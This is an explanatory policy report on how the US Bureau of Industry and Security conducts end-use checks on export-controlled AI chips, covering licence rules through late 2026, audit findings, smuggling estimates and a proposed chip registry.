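# End-use checks on export-controlled AI chips, and what a chip registry would add

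## What is an end-use check?

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a business abroad to confirm that the business is genuine and that the American goods it has ordered or received are at the declared address and being used as declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs these checks for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Its export control officers, who are posted at US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. Since October 2022, the goods subject to these checks have included the chips used to train and run large AI models.

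According to the International Trade Administration's guide *U.S. Export Controls*, a check tests whether the recipient is legitimate and reliable, whether it follows its licence conditions, and whether it has used, resold or moved the goods within the rules. A company that passes will find later purchases easier. A company that BIS cannot verify, or that prevents the visit, may face closer scrutiny of its next licence application or be put on a public list. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy a check could not confirm. The Entity List is harsher because exports to anyone on it need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

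A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on a licence application, when only the buyer can be checked. A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have shipped, so the officer can ask to see them. Both concern the end user, the party the exporter has declared as the final holder and user of the goods. They are meant to catch or prevent diversion, the movement of goods to a place, party or use that BIS did not authorise.

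### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind the export control system. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) title, provides for limits on exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of US security. BIS implements that policy through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

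The chip rules target China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of controls to 2018 and lists its stated aims as restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors and its ability to make them, and curtailing its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. When BIS revised its October 2023 rules, it described the chips as "critical for military advantage".

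The Act states that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere, which is the standard objection to this kind of policy. But buyers could not easily get AI chips elsewhere in early 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked at 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China whose training hardware was publicly known, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Chinese developers still wanted American chips, so the controls could have an effect and smugglers had a market.

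### The three lawful routes

BIS lists controlled chips under the number 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them under 4A090. Some official texts from 2026 call these "Super Intelligence" (SI) items, where earlier texts said AI. Many of the chips never enter the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them and other Asian plants build them into servers, but BIS still claims jurisdiction over them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains subject to them after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

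The law also applies after the first sale. It covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which the U.S. Code defines as a change in the end use or end user within the same foreign country. A company in Malaysia that sells its servers to another company there has made an in-country transfer. If it needed permission and did not ask for it, the sale is diversion, even though the servers never left the country.

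A seller can lawfully move a controlled chip under a licence, under a licence exception, or with no licence where the rules require none. To get a licence, the seller applies to BIS and names the parties, and BIS may attach conditions to its approval. A licence exception lets any seller who meets its written terms ship without applying. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes two exceptions for weaker chips not meant for data centres, both of which required a written purchase order. Notified Advanced Computing, which applied to China, also required the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer, while Advanced Computing Authorized, which applied to a different set of countries, required no notice.

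Everything else goes without a licence. A German company that buys chips for its own data centre in Germany is the ordinary case.

BIS can make a pre-license check only if someone has applied for a licence. When chips are exported under a licence exception or don't require a licence, BIS can only check after delivery, and the visiting officer has no licence file to compare with the chips on site.

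### The legal authority for checks

The clearest legal authority for end-use checks is section 1761(a)(7) of the 2018 Act, which empowers the Secretary of Commerce to "conduct prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications". A neighbouring paragraph permits investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". Under section 1755(b)(2)(E), the government is also to have policies and procedures for monitoring the end use of exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

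The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2015) title still included a provision from the older statute that let Commerce officials conduct such checks "outside the United States" on "items licensed for export". The 2018 wording mentions neither limit, which helps BIS because so many controlled chips have moved without a licence.

Persons abroad, including foreign recipients, who must keep records under the EAR or a licence must produce them when an authorised BIS official asks, and let the official inspect and copy them free of charge. This duty comes from section 762.7(b) of the EAR, which BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* sets out. Paragraph (b) does not provide for the subpoena and federal court enforcement that BIS can use under paragraph (a) when a person in the United States refuses.

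Authority to inspect records, such as a purchase ledger, does not include access to a server room. No US statute can give an American officer the right to enter a building in another country, so the visit depends on consent. The penalties BIS can threaten abroad are mostly commercial, such as refusing further licences or adding a company to a trade restriction list.

Under the Act, the information BIS gathers through licence applications and enforcement is also exempt from public disclosure, unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, can obtain this information, but the public mostly sees totals, audit reports and court cases.

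### Who needs a licence in December 2026

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 include other countries that BIS treats with caution, and A:5 and A:6 contain closer partners. The map below shows the position after BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026.

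| Recipient | Licence for controlled chips? | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Yes | BIS reviews some chips for China and Macau case by case |
| A company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places | Yes | The address of the subsidiary makes no difference |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries outside A:5 and A:6 | Yes | In force since November 2023 |
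| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Not for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files monthly reports |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not where every party is on the pre-approved list |
| Elsewhere | Generally no | Yes for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

In January 2026, BIS loosened the policy in the top row. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United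 States for use there. Another requires the recipient to screen its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule about parent companies dates from November 2023, and exporters had begun to wonder whether it still applied. Mondaq reports that BIS confirmed it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The row for D:1 and D:4 has the same origin. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries it covered at the time, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. The five countries BIS added in November 2026 were not on that list.

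In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required a licence for controlled chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for eighteen months. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were by then regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Locally owned companies in these four countries could generally buy controlled chips without a licence, so BIS had no application on which to base a pre-license check in some of the places where diversion was most likely.

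The November rule closes that gap and, as BIS confirms, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in the five countries. BIS will review applications case by case, considering how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so it can apply to resales of chips that arrived before the rule.

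The exemption for American-owned recipients is large because US cloud companies are among the world's biggest buyers of these chips. By the first business day of the month after an exempt sale, the exporter must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name and stock number, the chips' processing performance, the quantity and the date. This is much more than BIS used to receive for such sales. But National Law Review's account of the required contents does not include serial numbers, so BIS will know, for example, that a company in Johor received 4,000 of a certain chip in March, but will not be able to identify the individual chips from the report.

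US export controls on the United Arab Emirates have changed twice in a year. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, citing its status as a US Major Defense Partner, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). This eased controls on most goods more than on AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes a list of parties that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that access is for approved entities only. The November rule then set a licence requirement for the whole country, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

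BIS may still amend any of this. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, but this one remains open to comment until mid-January 2027.

### Why chips are hard to follow

Export controls developed around goods that are hard to lose track of. A large machine tool, for example, weighs several tons and sits on its own foundation, so its absence from a factory would be obvious. Its maker sells a modest number each year and often sends technicians to service them.

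An AI chip fits in a hand, and manufacturers ship them by the million. A chip usually reaches its user inside a server, after passing through a server builder, a distributor and perhaps a reseller or two. Chips of the same model look alike. They are also worth a lot for their size. CNAS cites press reports of a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. Chinese sellers told reporters that they work with several distributors at once, buy through shell companies overseas, and label shipments as tea or toys.

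### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled into China, but CNAS estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of the computing capacity China acquired that year for training AI models. Estimates of that share range from 1 to 40 percent.

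The figure of 140,000 smuggled chips comes from a simulation of two ways in which large-scale smuggling probably works. Each input, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, has a range of plausible values, taken from reported cases where possible. The model ran many times with values drawn from those ranges. The result is an extrapolation from press coverage, and CNAS presents it as a distribution of possible outcomes and does not claim that anyone has confirmed the figure.

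The same researchers also found some support in online listings. They searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, which seems right, because two sellers can advertise the same chips and a seller can advertise chips he only hopes to get. So there is good evidence that smuggling was a business of some size in 2024, but not enough to tell whether it involved 30,000 chips or 300,000.

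The evidence also covers only 2024. CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after Washington restricted another chip, the Nvidia H20, in April 2025. But BIS has since opened a legal path for the H200, and for much of the period Chinese companies could rent time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is much easier than smuggling and was apparently within the law as BIS then enforced it.

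The two smuggling methods in the model matter more for end-use checks than the median does. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. A visit has a fair chance of detecting this, because a shell company tends to have no data centre to show. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and forward only some of the chips. An officer who visits that company will find a working data centre full of genuine chips. The officer has to know how many chips should be there to notice that some are missing, and which chips should be there to notice a substitution.

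A proposed chip registry is meant to supply that knowledge. It would be a database that lists each controlled chip's unique identifier, expected holder and expected location. Owners or sellers would update it whenever someone resells, moves, loses or destroys a chip. CNAS recommends a step in this direction, a duty to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and believes BIS could impose it under its existing powers.

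## How is a check chosen, carried out and rated?

An end-use check begins when an analyst selects an export transaction and ends when a supervisor approves a rating, with the visit in between. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) divides the process into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The audit covered goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, but the steps it describes apply to BIS's end-use checks in general.

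### Choosing the transaction

Analysts called export compliance specialists select the targets for end-use checks. They work in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, which also helps decide licence applications. Each year BIS gives them a targeting strategy that covers exports with and without a licence. It gives priority to high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and shipments to regions of strategic concern. The specialists are told of rule changes by email, as they were with the October 2022 chip controls.

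To find candidates, a specialist searches shipping records, licensing records, export transactions and intelligence reports. Other teams in the same office sometimes supply the names of companies identified through intelligence. The search is mostly manual because the databases cannot rank shipments by risk or raise an alert. The specialist queries them, filters the results and tracks possible targets in spreadsheets. Specialists largely decide for themselves how far back to look, and the auditors found one who went back 12 months and another who went back as far as five years. A supervisor then approves the selection.

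These records cover some chip sales much better than others. An exporter who ships servers out of the United States generally has to file an electronic record of the shipment, which the specialist can find. Servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia don't pass through the United States, so they produce no such filing. Until November 2026 many of those sales also needed no licence, so there was no application to search. BIS could still hear of them through intelligence or from the companies involved, but a specialist searching the usual databases would probably not have found them.

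BIS's guidance confirms that when the agency does know about a shipment made without a licence, it can choose it for a check like any other. *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a slide presentation by Scot Gonzales, BIS's officer in Frankfurt, describes one such case. An American company sold integrated circuits to a company in the United Kingdom. The sale required no licence, and the seller believed that the end user was also in the UK. The British company had put false information on its end-user statement, which the seller took at face value. A post-shipment verification uncovered the case.

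### Arranging the visit

Once the supervisor has approved a check, the specialist asks the exporter for papers. The usual requests are:

- the face of the export licence with all its conditions, if there is a licence
- the export declaration or the electronic export record
- shipping documents, such as an air waybill or bill of lading, a purchase order or an invoice
- a description of the product, with technical specifications and pictures if possible

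BIS does not require these to be obtained before a visit, so some officers go with less information than others. The specialist also notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and whoever will make the visit arranges the date with the US embassy and the host authorities.

An export control officer usually carries out the check. The officers are BIS special agents who join the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service during their posting, so they have law enforcement training and work under diplomatic arrangements. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. An analyst in Ottawa supports them. Each officer covers a region, and BIS lists Malaysia under the Singapore office.

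Where no officer is within reach, BIS can send a Sentinel team of special agents from the United States. According to BIS's *Sentinel Program* (2015), the teams do the same work as the resident officers. They assess the parties named in pending licence applications, visit companies that have received American goods and find out what became of the goods. They also explain US rules to foreign companies and meet host government officials.

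BIS wrote in 2015 that Sentinel teams made "many" of its checks. The programme now looks small. In its March 2026 reply to the Office of Inspector General, BIS described it as two agents in the United States who supplement the resident officers, and said the number of trips depends on the money available. This matters for chips because BIS introduced a licence requirement for Brazil in November 2026 and lists Brazil among the countries that no export control office covers. A visit to a Brazilian data centre would therefore normally fall to those two agents.

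The company learns of the check from a letter, according to Mondaq's summary of a BIS FAQ for foreign companies. The letter comes from the US embassy or consulate, or in some countries from the host government. It carries official letterhead or arrives from a US government email address, and the FAQ describes both so that companies can recognise a fake. The letter identifies the transactions BIS wants to confirm and asks the company to arrange a visit as soon as possible.

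The company knows in advance that a check is coming and which goods the officer will ask about. A programme that depends on consent could hardly work without this notice, and honest companies need time to find their invoices. But it also allows a dishonest company to borrow servers to show the officer or prepare a false explanation.

### At the site

The officer starts by explaining the purpose of the visit and going through the transactions named in the letter. BIS wants to meet someone who understands the business as a whole and someone who can answer questions about those transactions. At a data centre, these might be the managing director and the head of purchasing. The exporter is usually not there.

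The next step is to check the records. The FAQ mentions air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, which are enough to show that the transaction took place as described. Gonzales adds packing lists, purchase orders, customer contact details, product specifications and any export licence. He includes customer details because he wants to follow the goods from the exporter to the end user, and the company under inspection may be a distributor that has already sold them. According to his slides, BIS collects and evaluates records for more than 2,000 shipments a year. He stresses that a request is routine and does not necessarily mean BIS suspects anything.

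The records may be wrong for innocent reasons. Gonzales reports that companies are often unfamiliar with their own country's trade controls and leave permits to freight forwarders. Some licence applications do not name the real end user. An officer therefore has to tell a careless company from a deceptive one, often based on a single meeting.

Finally, the officer asks to see the goods. If the company no longer has them, it must show what became of them, for example with resale papers. BIS calls this the disposition of the goods. Such papers are weaker proof than seeing the goods, because a resale invoice doesn't prove that the goods went to the buyer it names. BIS may need to visit that buyer to find out.

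Neither the FAQ as Mondaq describes it nor the lists of documents from Gonzales and the Office of Inspector General mention serial numbers. A packing list or invoice may include them, and an officer could ask for them. In Mondaq, a law firm advises exporters of controlled equipment to prepare for a check by insisting on installation records and delivery confirmation by serial number, and by keeping both for at least five years. If an exporter doesn't do this, the officer may have only papers that identify a model and a quantity, not individual machines.

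A pre-license check is simpler because there are no goods to inspect. The officer looks at whether the company exists, whether its address and business match the application, and whether it seems likely to divert what it has ordered. BIS tries to finish these checks quickly because the application is on hold until they are done.

### The three ratings

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings.

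| Rating | What the officer found | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user complies fully with the licence terms and the EAR | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or diversion | Watch list and an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Watch list and possibly the Unverified List |

An officer may be unable to complete a check because the company won't cooperate, keeps the officer out of part of the site, or can't be found. The rating also applies when the officer gets in and talks to everyone but still cannot establish where the goods are.

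The specialist has five days after the check to enter the results, the recommended rating and any follow-up in BIS's case management system. A supervisor reviews the entry, decides the final rating and closes the check. The auditors found that photographs and shipping papers did not always come with the trip report, so the supervisor, who was not at the site, relies mainly on the report itself.

The watch list is internal to the Office of Enforcement Analysis. According to the Office of Inspector General, it flags parties for closer screening when they appear in licence applications. It is therefore useful mainly where a licence is required. A data centre operator on the list would not face that screening when buying chips in a country where BIS requires no licence.

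An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether someone has broken the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. An unfavorable rating therefore starts an investigation. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, so chips that a company resold in 2026 could be obsolete by the time BIS imposes a penalty.

When a check is rated unverified, the specialist nominates the company for the Unverified List, according to the auditors' outline of the process. The targeting strategy says only that some circumstances could warrant a nomination. In practice, specialists have not nominated companies even in clear cases, including one company that ignored BIS's request and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly located.

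### What the Unverified List costs

BIS explained in 2002 that the Unverified List was meant to warn exporters. Section 744.15(c) of the EAR gives three examples of grounds for a listing: the company cannot show what happened to the goods; BIS cannot confirm that the company exists or is what it claims to be, perhaps because nobody answers at its address; or the check cannot go ahead because the host government does not cooperate. BIS's general FAQ describes the list more loosely, as parties that "have not cooperated" with post-shipment checks. That is unfair to some of them, since a company willing to be checked can still be listed because its government blocked the visit. If the government keeps blocking the check for 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

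A company can fail a check even if BIS finds no violation. Mondaq gives the examples of a company that moved offices without updating its registration, a receptionist who didn't pass on the embassy's letter, and a plant manager who couldn't find a two-year-old invoice. Any of these could have the same result as diversion. An unverified rating can hurt a company sooner than an unfavorable one because the Unverified List is public, while the first effects of an unfavorable rating stay inside BIS.

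A listing changes the company's purchases in three ways:

- **No licence exceptions.** Sellers can no longer use them for a transaction that involves the company. They must apply for a licence or stop shipping.
- **A signed statement.** Before any sale that needs no licence, the seller must obtain what BIS calls a UVL statement from the company.
- **More filing.** The exporter must file an electronic record of every export to the company, whatever its value or destination.

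According to Mondaq's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down On Uncooperative Foreign Governments With Broad Implications*, the statement must give the company's name, the end user's address, and the final use and user of the goods. It must also contain a promise not to use or pass on the goods in ways the EAR prohibit. An authorised representative signs it, and the company agrees to future end-use checks.

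A listing also burdens exporters. They face extra paperwork, and BIS treats a listed company's name in a transaction as a "red flag" that the seller must resolve before going ahead. The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) reports that Lambda Research, an American software company, settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million in October 2026. BIS alleged that the company had supplied software, maintenance and updates to parties on the Entity List and the Unverified List. Selling through distributors did not protect it, because the transaction documents named the final customer. However, the customers that The Legal 500 discusses by name were on the Entity List, so the settlement is a poor guide to the penalty for ignoring an Unverified List entry alone.

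Companies can ask BIS to take them off the list, and many succeed. Gonzales counts 43 removals of companies in China, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates in fiscal year 2022. BIS added 33 Chinese parties that year.

For controlled chips, the effect of a listing depends on where the buyer is. A company in China already needs a licence, so the listing mostly adds another reason to refuse one. A local company in Germany generally needs no licence for the same chips. If it is listed, it can still lawfully receive them, provided it signs the statement and the seller is satisfied that the red flag has an innocent explanation.

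A listing also hurts only a company that wants to keep operating under its current name. Being on a public US government list is a serious problem for a cloud provider with real customers and a continuing need for American hardware. But a shell company set up to pass on one or two orders may have finished its work by the time the embassy writes, and its owners can register another company under a different name.

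### An invented example

This example is hypothetical. In April 2026, a server builder in California sells 64 servers, each with eight controlled chips, to a distributor in Singapore. At about $50,000 per chip, the price in press reports that CNAS cites, the order of 512 chips is worth roughly $26 million. The distributor resells the servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, just across the border. Nobody needs a licence, because no party has a Chinese parent and the November rule is seven months away.

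That summer, a BIS specialist searches the export records for advanced chips bound for Southeast Asia and finds the shipment. The record shows the exporter, distributor, type of goods, quantity, value and date. The record may not mention Johor, because the distributor was the customer. After a supervisor approves a check, the specialist asks the server builder for the purchase order, invoice, air waybill and specification sheet. The purchase order names the data centre as the end user.

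The case goes to the export control officer in Singapore, and a letter naming the April order goes to the data centre. Before leaving, the officer knows the seller, the buyer, the server model, and how many servers there should be and where. The officer has no licence file with conditions to check, and the papers in this case don't include serial numbers.

The officer has also been told nothing about the rest of the building. Suppose the data centre had already bought 200 servers of the same model from another supplier, who shipped them from Taiwan, and has since sent the 64 new ones to China. It should now hold 264 servers with 2,112 chips, but it holds only the 200 old servers.

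The officer arrives in October. The general manager and the purchasing manager produce the distributor's invoice, the waybill from Singapore and the Malaysian customs declaration, all of them genuine, because the servers BIS asked about did come to Johor. All 64 are now in China, so the managers show the officer a row of 64 other servers of the same model. The quantity and model match, and the company is plainly a working data centre. The officer recommends a favorable rating, the specialist records it within five days and a supervisor closes the check.

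If the purchasing manager had admitted that some of the servers went to a buyer in Shenzhen, the rating would have been unfavorable, and the specialist would have had to open an investigative lead. If the managers had said the servers were in a customer's locked room and they had no key, the officer could not have completed the check, and the data centre could have ended up on the Unverified List even if all 64 servers were in the room.

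The officer in the example made no obvious mistake. BIS asked whether 64 servers from one sale were in Johor, and the officer could see 64 servers there. To catch the deception, the officer would have needed either the serial numbers of the 64 sold or the figure of 264 for the whole site. The managers could have supplied both, but they were the ones being inspected.

If the same order had come in December 2026, the server builder would have needed a licence, since the data centre is Malaysian-owned. BIS could have visited the site before deciding, and the officer who came back after delivery would have had the application and licence conditions to work from. But those documents would have covered only the 64 servers in the order, and not the other 200, which came from a different seller before the rule took effect.

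## How many checks are made, and what do the audits find?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, the twelve months to the end of September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the visits.

BIS recorded 2,988 checks for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 together, or about 1,500 a year. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries for fiscal year 2024. The 2025 total is more than a quarter higher, although BIS had about as many people abroad as before. The officers may have used their time better or made shorter visits, but the totals don't show which.

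None of these documents shows how many of the checks concerned AI chips. BIS's annual report does not break the 1,840 checks down by product or give the ratings. Congress may see more, because a 2025 law requires BIS to report to congressional committees every year on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

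BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025 but made only about one pre-license visit a week worldwide, or roughly one for every 560 applications. The November 2026 rule lets BIS visit more buyers before it decides, but this will make little difference unless BIS also starts making these visits more often.

### Officers and money

BIS told the auditors that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in 10 locations during fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Three of those locations had opened only in 2022. If 11 officers made 88 percent of the checks in 2025, they averaged nearly 150 each that year, or about three a week.

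The Sentinel teams, which cover countries without an officer, work faster. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts their usual pace at 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six each working day, including travel. That leaves time to read some invoices and look at some crates, but hardly enough to inspect a data centre with thousands of chips. The programme also has no budget line of its own, so BIS has to find the money for each trip elsewhere.

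BIS asked Congress for $303 million and 18 more officers overseas for fiscal year 2026. It received $235 million, up from $191 million in 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions. In 2024, the unit had $86 million and 247 positions.

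Kessler also said that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas, about twice the old figure, but he did not say where the additional officials were. Some of the 25 may be posts that BIS has funded but not yet filled, since its online list of posts has only the eleven officers and the analyst. Kessler asked for enough money to raise the total to 65.

The published figure for Southeast Asia is one officer. BIS's *ECO: Singapore* lists the post's territory as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* also counts one officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, and calls the region central to AI chip smuggling. BIS may have sent some of its new staff there, but it has not published a new number. If it hasn't added staff, one person with time for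 about 150 visits a year is responsible for four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule.

Where officers are posted can leave large gaps in coverage. The Senate subcommittee's staff examined exports by four American chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) to Armenia and Georgia, two countries that reports had linked to Russian procurement. The combined exports nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, and exports to Armenia in 2023 were almost 12 times their 2021 level. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia. BIS officials told the staff that they would make many more checks if they could hire more officers.

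### The audit of May 2026

The Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit examined the quality of the checks. It did not study exports of AI chips. The auditors selected the 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS's case management system identified as mainly about Russia or Belarus. (The Senate staff report has 1,304 Russia-related checks for the same two years. Neither document explains the difference, but BIS may have used a broader definition when it answered the Senate.)

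The results still matter for chips, because checks on chips go through the same office and the same case management system.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The auditors reviewed 157 of these checks in detail: all 38 unfavorable ones, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favorable ones they picked by judgement. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks and the supervisors who approved the selections and ratings.

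For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent, the case management system lacked supporting records, such as shipping papers or evidence officers collected on site. When the auditors asked, specialists produced documents for 79 of the 111. For seven, they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. The 71 percent can't be generalized to all 676 checks, because the auditors deliberately filled their sample with checks that had gone badly. Still, gaps this common can hamper later checks. If an officer photographs the serial numbers on a rack of servers and the photograph stays in a specialist's email, an officer who returns two years later cannot tell whether the same servers are still there.

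Most of the eight specialists did not indicate that they used BIS's annual targeting strategy, and one was not familiar with it. None carried out a risk assessment for their region or recorded the analysis behind their choice of checks. Supervisors told the auditors that they checked entries for accuracy, but did not mention checking whether the choices fitted BIS's priorities. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export databases, so experienced colleagues gave them spreadsheets to search manually, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

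BIS told the auditors that a company with an unverified rating should go on the internal watch list within days. Specialists met or came close to that standard for 26 of the 94 unverified checks. In 53 cases they made the entry at least 60 days after the check had closed, with the longest delay being 706 days, and in the other 15 they made no entry. They made 19 of the late entries only after the auditors had asked about them.

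Other follow-up was also inconsistent. Specialists failed to open an investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to an entry on the public Unverified List, and specialists conceded that they should have nominated companies in 19 more cases. BIS blamed staff turnover and the workload at the height of the new sanctions on Russia.

Even leads that BIS opens on time don't bring quick results. BIS reported in its 2026 budget request that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work. BIS opened 290 cases about Russia and Belarus during the audit period and had closed seven of them. The auditors had also planned to assess how well BIS prosecuted violations, but they dropped this because seven cases were too few to judge.

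### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 of them in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and 99 were still open in the case management system when the auditors checked.

Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99 checks. They had carried out most of the other 76, but the specialists had not rated them and sent them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. Because of these delays, 13 checks with bad results had not led to a watch list entry, and five had not led to an investigative lead.

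BIS's managers learned all this from the auditors. The case management system cannot send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to open the records one by one to see which checks are outstanding. BIS intends to replace the system, so it does not plan to add reminders.

At BIS's request, the public version of the audit omits what the 23 unchecked shipments contained, but it gives their total value as $1.75 million. At the CNAS price of about $50,000 per chip, that would buy fewer than five eight-chip servers. So BIS did not lose track of a large quantity of AI chips through these shipments, unless the sellers badly understated the values. It is more worrying that BIS approved visits and then failed to notice that it had not made them.

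BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, both for closer supervision, but disputed their overall conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" on China and Hong Kong. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. That is true, and in July Kessler could point to large penalties and an indictment over servers diverted through Southeast Asia. But the Office of Inspector General replied that the checks are BIS's main way of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted. A penalty in one case does not show where other shipments are.

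### One percent of what?

In both audits, the Office of Inspector General wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. In the May audit, it added that such a low share gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS objected, and the dispute is unresolved.

"Less than 1 percent" is a generous way to put it. The June audit includes the figures for China and Hong Kong, to which the last column here adds the arithmetic:

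| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |

BIS objected that this compares its checks with the wrong total, because most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no danger and so don't need checks. It also noted that its staff and travel budget limit how many checks it can make. The Office of Inspector General replied that these limits make it more important to choose the right shipments, and did not change its text.

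BIS is right that the share of all exports it checks is a poor measure of how well it watches the dangerous ones, since the total includes goods such as soybeans. For AI chips, the total also leaves out relevant shipments, such as servers sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The useful figure would be the share of controlled-chip shipments that BIS checks, regardless of where they started, but neither side has provided it. A low share would not necessarily be a failure, because a small random sample can reveal a lot if it is drawn from a complete list.

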